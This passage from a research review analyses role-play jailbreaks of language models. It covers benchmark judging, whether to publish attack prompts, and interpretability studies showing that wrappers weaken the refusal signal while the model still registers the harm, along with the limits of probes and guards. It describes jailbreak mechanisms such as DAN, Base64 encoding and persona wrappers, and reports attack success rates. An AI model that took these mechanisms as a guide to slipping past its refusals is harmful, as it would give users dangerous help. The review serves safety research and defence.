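A group of language models judges the responses. They first look for a refusal and decode the response if necessary, then score it from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. "Enablement" measures whether it gives the user practical help. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale makes a response unsafe. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

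This scoring suits role-play better than garak's method, which only checks for a refusal. If a character condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it, the response gets 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it counts as unsafe. A neutral story about a crime would normally get 1 for legitimization and could count as safe.

The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 859 responses. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had chosen it from several candidates, giving priority to catching unsafe responses even if that meant more false alarms.

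The human labels have weaknesses too. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses, and their agreement was high on the final verdict (0.88) but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. A single person labelled the remaining responses.

The 37.9% error rate can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses would flag at least that share even if every response was safe, but this judge flagged only 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% under attack. The responses in the human-labelled set must have been harder to judge, so the judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown.

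The published gap in unsafe rates is accurate only if the judge makes similar errors with and without an attack. Suppose 7% of responses were actually unsafe in both conditions, and the judge missed 16.4% of those. If it also wrongly flagged 5.6% of safe responses without an attack and 13.8% under attack, it would report unsafe rates of about 11.1% and 18.7%. The difference would almost exactly match the published gap, even though the attacks had no effect.

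This is an extreme case. Judge errors could explain the 21-point gap for the smaller models only if the error rates differed by much more, so the attacks probably did affect those models. But a difference in the judge's errors could easily account for a few points, which is enough to reverse the sign of a small gap.

Role-play could be especially prone to this problem, because a safe response in the voice of a villain may sound harmful. In its version 0.7 statement, MLCommons recommended that evaluators check the judge separately for each family of attacks. The version 1.0 paper gives only overall error rates, so it's unclear how much of role-play's 35.7% comes from the judge's errors. The benchmark's grades compare each model with a reference model, which should cancel some of the error that all models share but won't cancel errors caused by one model's writing style.

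### What the published results leave out

MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and gap, but gives results for hazards and attack categories only as averages across all eight models, so readers can't tell which models were vulnerable to role-play. An average of 35.7% could mean that all eight models had rates near 36%, or that the five larger ones had rates of 12% and the three smaller ones 75%. In the second case, role-play would mainly be a problem for small models.

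Maple and colleagues withhold these details partly because they can't yet give proper margins of error. The judge returns only a yes or no, and each hazard has just 24 seeds. They expect to publish more detail in later versions, but plan to keep reporting results for indiscriminate weapons only as averages across models, because the worst possible harm is so severe.

The panel also has no closed models, such as Claude or the main GPT models. The researchers left these out partly because the providers' terms may forbid this kind of test and because running open models let them control who kept the prompts. They expect complete systems with extra filters to do better than models alone.

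Other projects test closed models, though with different attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's summary of its July 2026 tests, instead reports how much a jailbreak costs. An attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain for $24, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Averages from eight open models are therefore a poor guide to any particular closed model.

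### Public or private attack prompts

MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts, the code that generates them or the names of the specific attacks. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, publishes its prompts and requires researchers who submit an attack to do the same. *JailbreakBench* argues that many jailbreak studies can't be reproduced because the researchers withhold their prompts, use private code or rely on commercial models that keep changing.

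Open prompts also let outsiders find mistakes. Because JailbreakHub's data was public, Piet and colleagues could find the problems with its templates, and Souly and colleagues could find the problems with its questions. Nobody outside MLCommons' group of reviewers can check whether its 35.7% comes from strong role-play attacks or from responses that the judge misread.

One argument for secrecy is that a tested set of prompts, with results showing which ones work on which model, would save an attacker time. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible, so they base their decisions on the worst realistic harm. But all the attacks come from existing sources, so secrecy mainly protects the choice of attacks, their tuned settings and the detailed results.

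The second argument is that public prompts stop being a fair test, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and improve their scores without making their models more secure. Public jailbreak collections already have this contamination problem. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason.

MLCommons' own protection is incomplete because its seeds come from a public set. A model trained on those plain requests might refuse them more often without resisting the attacks any better. Its baseline would then improve and its Resilience Gap would grow, so it would look less robust than a model that had never seen the requests. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from a private set.

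Benchmarks also have options between full release and secrecy. MLCommons keeps complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. This allows some checking, but MLCommons decides who gets access. Other benchmarks restrict access to their data or regularly generate new prompts. A benchmark could also publish each set of prompts after replacing it. Outsiders could then check old results without seeing the current test, although attackers would still get prompts that might work on older models.

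## What role-play changes inside a model

Comparing a model's answers to harmful requests with and without role-play shows that role-play often gets the model to comply, but not why. The model's internal state may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so even though the model answers. In the second case, a classifier that reads the internal state could still catch the request.

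### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways for safety training to fail. The first is competing objectives. Models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, a conflict that Yu and colleagues also describe. Wei and colleagues include a third objective, continuing text plausibly, which can also work against refusal. DAN, one of their examples, uses both instruction-following and plausible continuation. It gives the model many instructions, and it requires the answer to start with a label after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

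The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more kinds of text in pretraining than in safety training, so it can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The main example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

Either explanation could apply to role-play. If competing objectives are the cause, the model should still represent the request as harmful, but the instructions around the request should outweigh its tendency to refuse. If poor generalisation is the cause, role-play should stop working once developers include it in safety training. In the simplest version of this second explanation, the model also fails to represent the request as harmful, because a request inside a story looks different from the ones it learned to refuse.

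Some results favour the second explanation. One popular role-play template got GPT-4 to answer 75% of 32 harmful requests but never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their results list a 9% success rate for one template. Claude refused a harmless control request inside these templates, so it may have learned to refuse the templates themselves instead of harmful requests. The training didn't carry over to other techniques, since at least one attack on Claude worked for each request.

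These tests looked only at answers, because outsiders can't see inside GPT-4 or Claude. Open models allow a more direct test.

### Measuring harm at two points in the prompt

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took harmful requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart to each request with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They gave both kinds of request to four open models, directly and inside four role-play wrappers, each made of a persona, a scenario and response instructions.

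The researchers recorded the models' activations at the request itself and at the few formatting tokens that the model reads just before it begins to answer, which they call assistant start. At each place, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that shows how differently the model processes the two kinds of request.

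Call this difference *r* for direct requests and *d* for wrapped ones. The score measures how much of the original difference remains inside the wrapper:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. If *r* were (4, 0) and *d* were (3, 2), the score would be 12 / 16 = 0.75. A score near 1 means the difference is about as strong as in direct requests, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains in its original direction. The score at the request is harmfulness retention (HR), and the score at assistant start is refusal transfer (RT).

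The researchers kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. They then compared the requests it stopped refusing when they added the wrapper with those it still refused.

### Harm registered, but no refusal

The researchers tested the largest model in the study, Llama-3.1-70B, with one of the wrappers on 520 AdvBench requests. Harmful compliance, meaning answers that give real help with the harmful goal, rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. The table shows its scores below those of the four main models.

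| Model | HR, refusal lost | RT, refusal lost | HR, refusal kept | RT, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.141 | 0.834 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.739 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.094 | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | 0.067 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.741 | 0.067 | 0.784 | 0.174 |

Qwen3 has no scores for kept refusals because it never refused a wrapped request. The 70B scores average all layers, while the other models' scores average only the last quarter, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

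On the 70B model, HR was only slightly lower where refusal turned into compliance (0.741) than where refusal held (0.784). HR would be much lower where the attack succeeded if role-play worked by hiding the harm. RT was 0.067 where the model complied and 0.174 where it refused. So the model still processed harmful and harmless requests differently while reading them, but much less of that difference remained when it began to answer, and the least remained where it complied. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation.

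RT was also far below 1 where the model kept refusing, so a weak signal at assistant start isn't enough to produce compliance.

The finding that the models still register the harm is less certain than the HR scores suggest. In these models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so instructions placed after the request can't affect HR. Part of the gap between HR and RT is therefore due to the models' design. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have lowered HR, but mostly didn't.

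RT measures a difference, so it could also fall if the wrapper makes harmless requests look more like harmful ones. There is some sign of this in one test on the smaller Llama, where an automated judge labelled 31.4% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful. The wrapper in that test included the scenario and instructions but no persona.

The results are evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which the model doesn't detect the harm. They don't show whether the cause is competing objectives or a narrower version of mismatched generalisation, in which the model has learned to refuse harmful direct requests but the refusals don't extend to role-play.

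### Changing the activations directly

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the activations at assistant start affect refusal by editing them without changing the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding back the part of the difference that the wrapper had removed brought refusal to 100% for all four wrappers. These results came from the best of many settings, tested on the same requests they had used to calculate the edit. On Qwen3, the same kind of edit raised refusal by 99.2 points for one wrapper and 0.2 for another.

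They also tested every combination of the wrappers' parts. Averaged over three models, harmful compliance was 13.9% with no wrapper, between 17.7% and 26.4% with any single part, and 80.2% with all three. The response instructions had the largest effect alone, which fits the idea of competing objectives, but even they raised compliance by only 12.5 percentage points.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of the scenario depended heavily on three attention heads, small units that carry information from one part of the text to another. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests. Replacing random groups of heads didn't have this effect. Most of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project, so the test isn't fully independent.

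These experiments show that the edited activations influence refusal, but they don't show that role-play works by lowering RT. Some of the edits were also imprecise. One that undid the average effect of the scenario raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so a model that used it as a defence would also refuse many harmless requests.

### Other accounts of the same change

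In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether the request could cause harm from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left that answer unchanged. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

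In contrast, an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), reports that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. But the attacks that lowered it most, which added distracting tasks or asked for poems, weren't the most successful. Where the signal is measured may also matter, because the end of a wrapped prompt comes after all the role-play instructions, whereas HR covers only the request.

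In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and found a direction in the models' activations that separates the default assistant character from the others. Persona jailbreaks got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Limiting how far activations could move from the assistant end of that direction cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four ability tests. None of those tests measured how well the model plays a character, the ability that this limit seems most likely to damage.

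Both accounts could be true, since leaving the assistant character could be what weakens the link between harm and refusal. But a role's distance from that character is a poor measure of its danger. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but only the demon role produced many harmful answers.

### Probes and unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreaks changed a model's activations in the same way, a probe trained on some of them should recognise the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained three kinds of probe on five open models to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the attempt would succeed.

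On familiar attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the probe. On the fifth, a Ministral model without safety fine-tuning, it was 74% to 79%.

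Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different internal features, though they allow that their probes may have missed shared ones. Measuring accuracy may also make the probes look worse on new attacks than they are. A new attack can shift all of a probe's scores up or down, which puts many prompts on the wrong side of a fixed threshold even if the probe still ranks them fairly well.

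The pattern in the Safety Relay study was more consistent, appearing with all four wrappers and with automatically generated role-play prompts. The two findings are compatible because these prompts were all role-play, while the 35 methods included misspellings and other techniques that may work quite differently.

### What this means for classifiers that read activations

A probe that looks for signs of refusal just before the answer would be weakest when a jailbreak is working. A probe that looks for harm in the request is more likely to detect the attack. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, which classifies prompts by the model's harm signal. Their online summary, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports 75% accuracy on persuasion attacks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A high HR doesn't guarantee a similar result on role-play,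 because HR compares averages over many requests, whereas a probe has to classify one prompt at a time. The researchers also knew which words were the request, while a probe in use would have to find them inside a long template.

Probes can also learn the wrong cue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that scored above 98% on familiar data but caught at most 43.4% of the harmful requests in two new datasets. They then replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, turning a question about bombs into one about bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions as harmless. Each probe had learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, so it could score well by recognising the dataset, as in Fomin's tests. Matched pairs like those in the Safety Relay study remove much of that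 shortcut.

Where a probe reads the prompt also affects how well it works. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the input after the user's message, read the activations there, then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the answer. On datasets left out of each probe's training, AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model that already scored near the maximum. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the real ones. The gain may therefore come from giving the model a classification task, which is roughly the opposite of what a role-play template does. The experiment doesn't report role-play separately, so this remains a guess.

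### Guard models that read only text

Neither the Safety Relay study nor Kirch and colleagues measured a separate guard model. A guard such as Llama Guard has no access to the chat model's activations. A low RT in the chat model therefore can't explain why a text guard misses a wrapped request, and a high HR doesn't mean the guard has detected the harm.

Something similar could still happen inside a guard, since some of the guards Young tested answered role-play prompts instead of classifying them. Researchers could test this by giving a guard the same matched requests and measuring the difference between them at the request and again just before the verdict. If the difference were strong at the request but weak before the verdict, the guard would have detected the harm but not used it in the verdict. If it were weak at both points, the template would have prevented the guard from detecting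 the harm.
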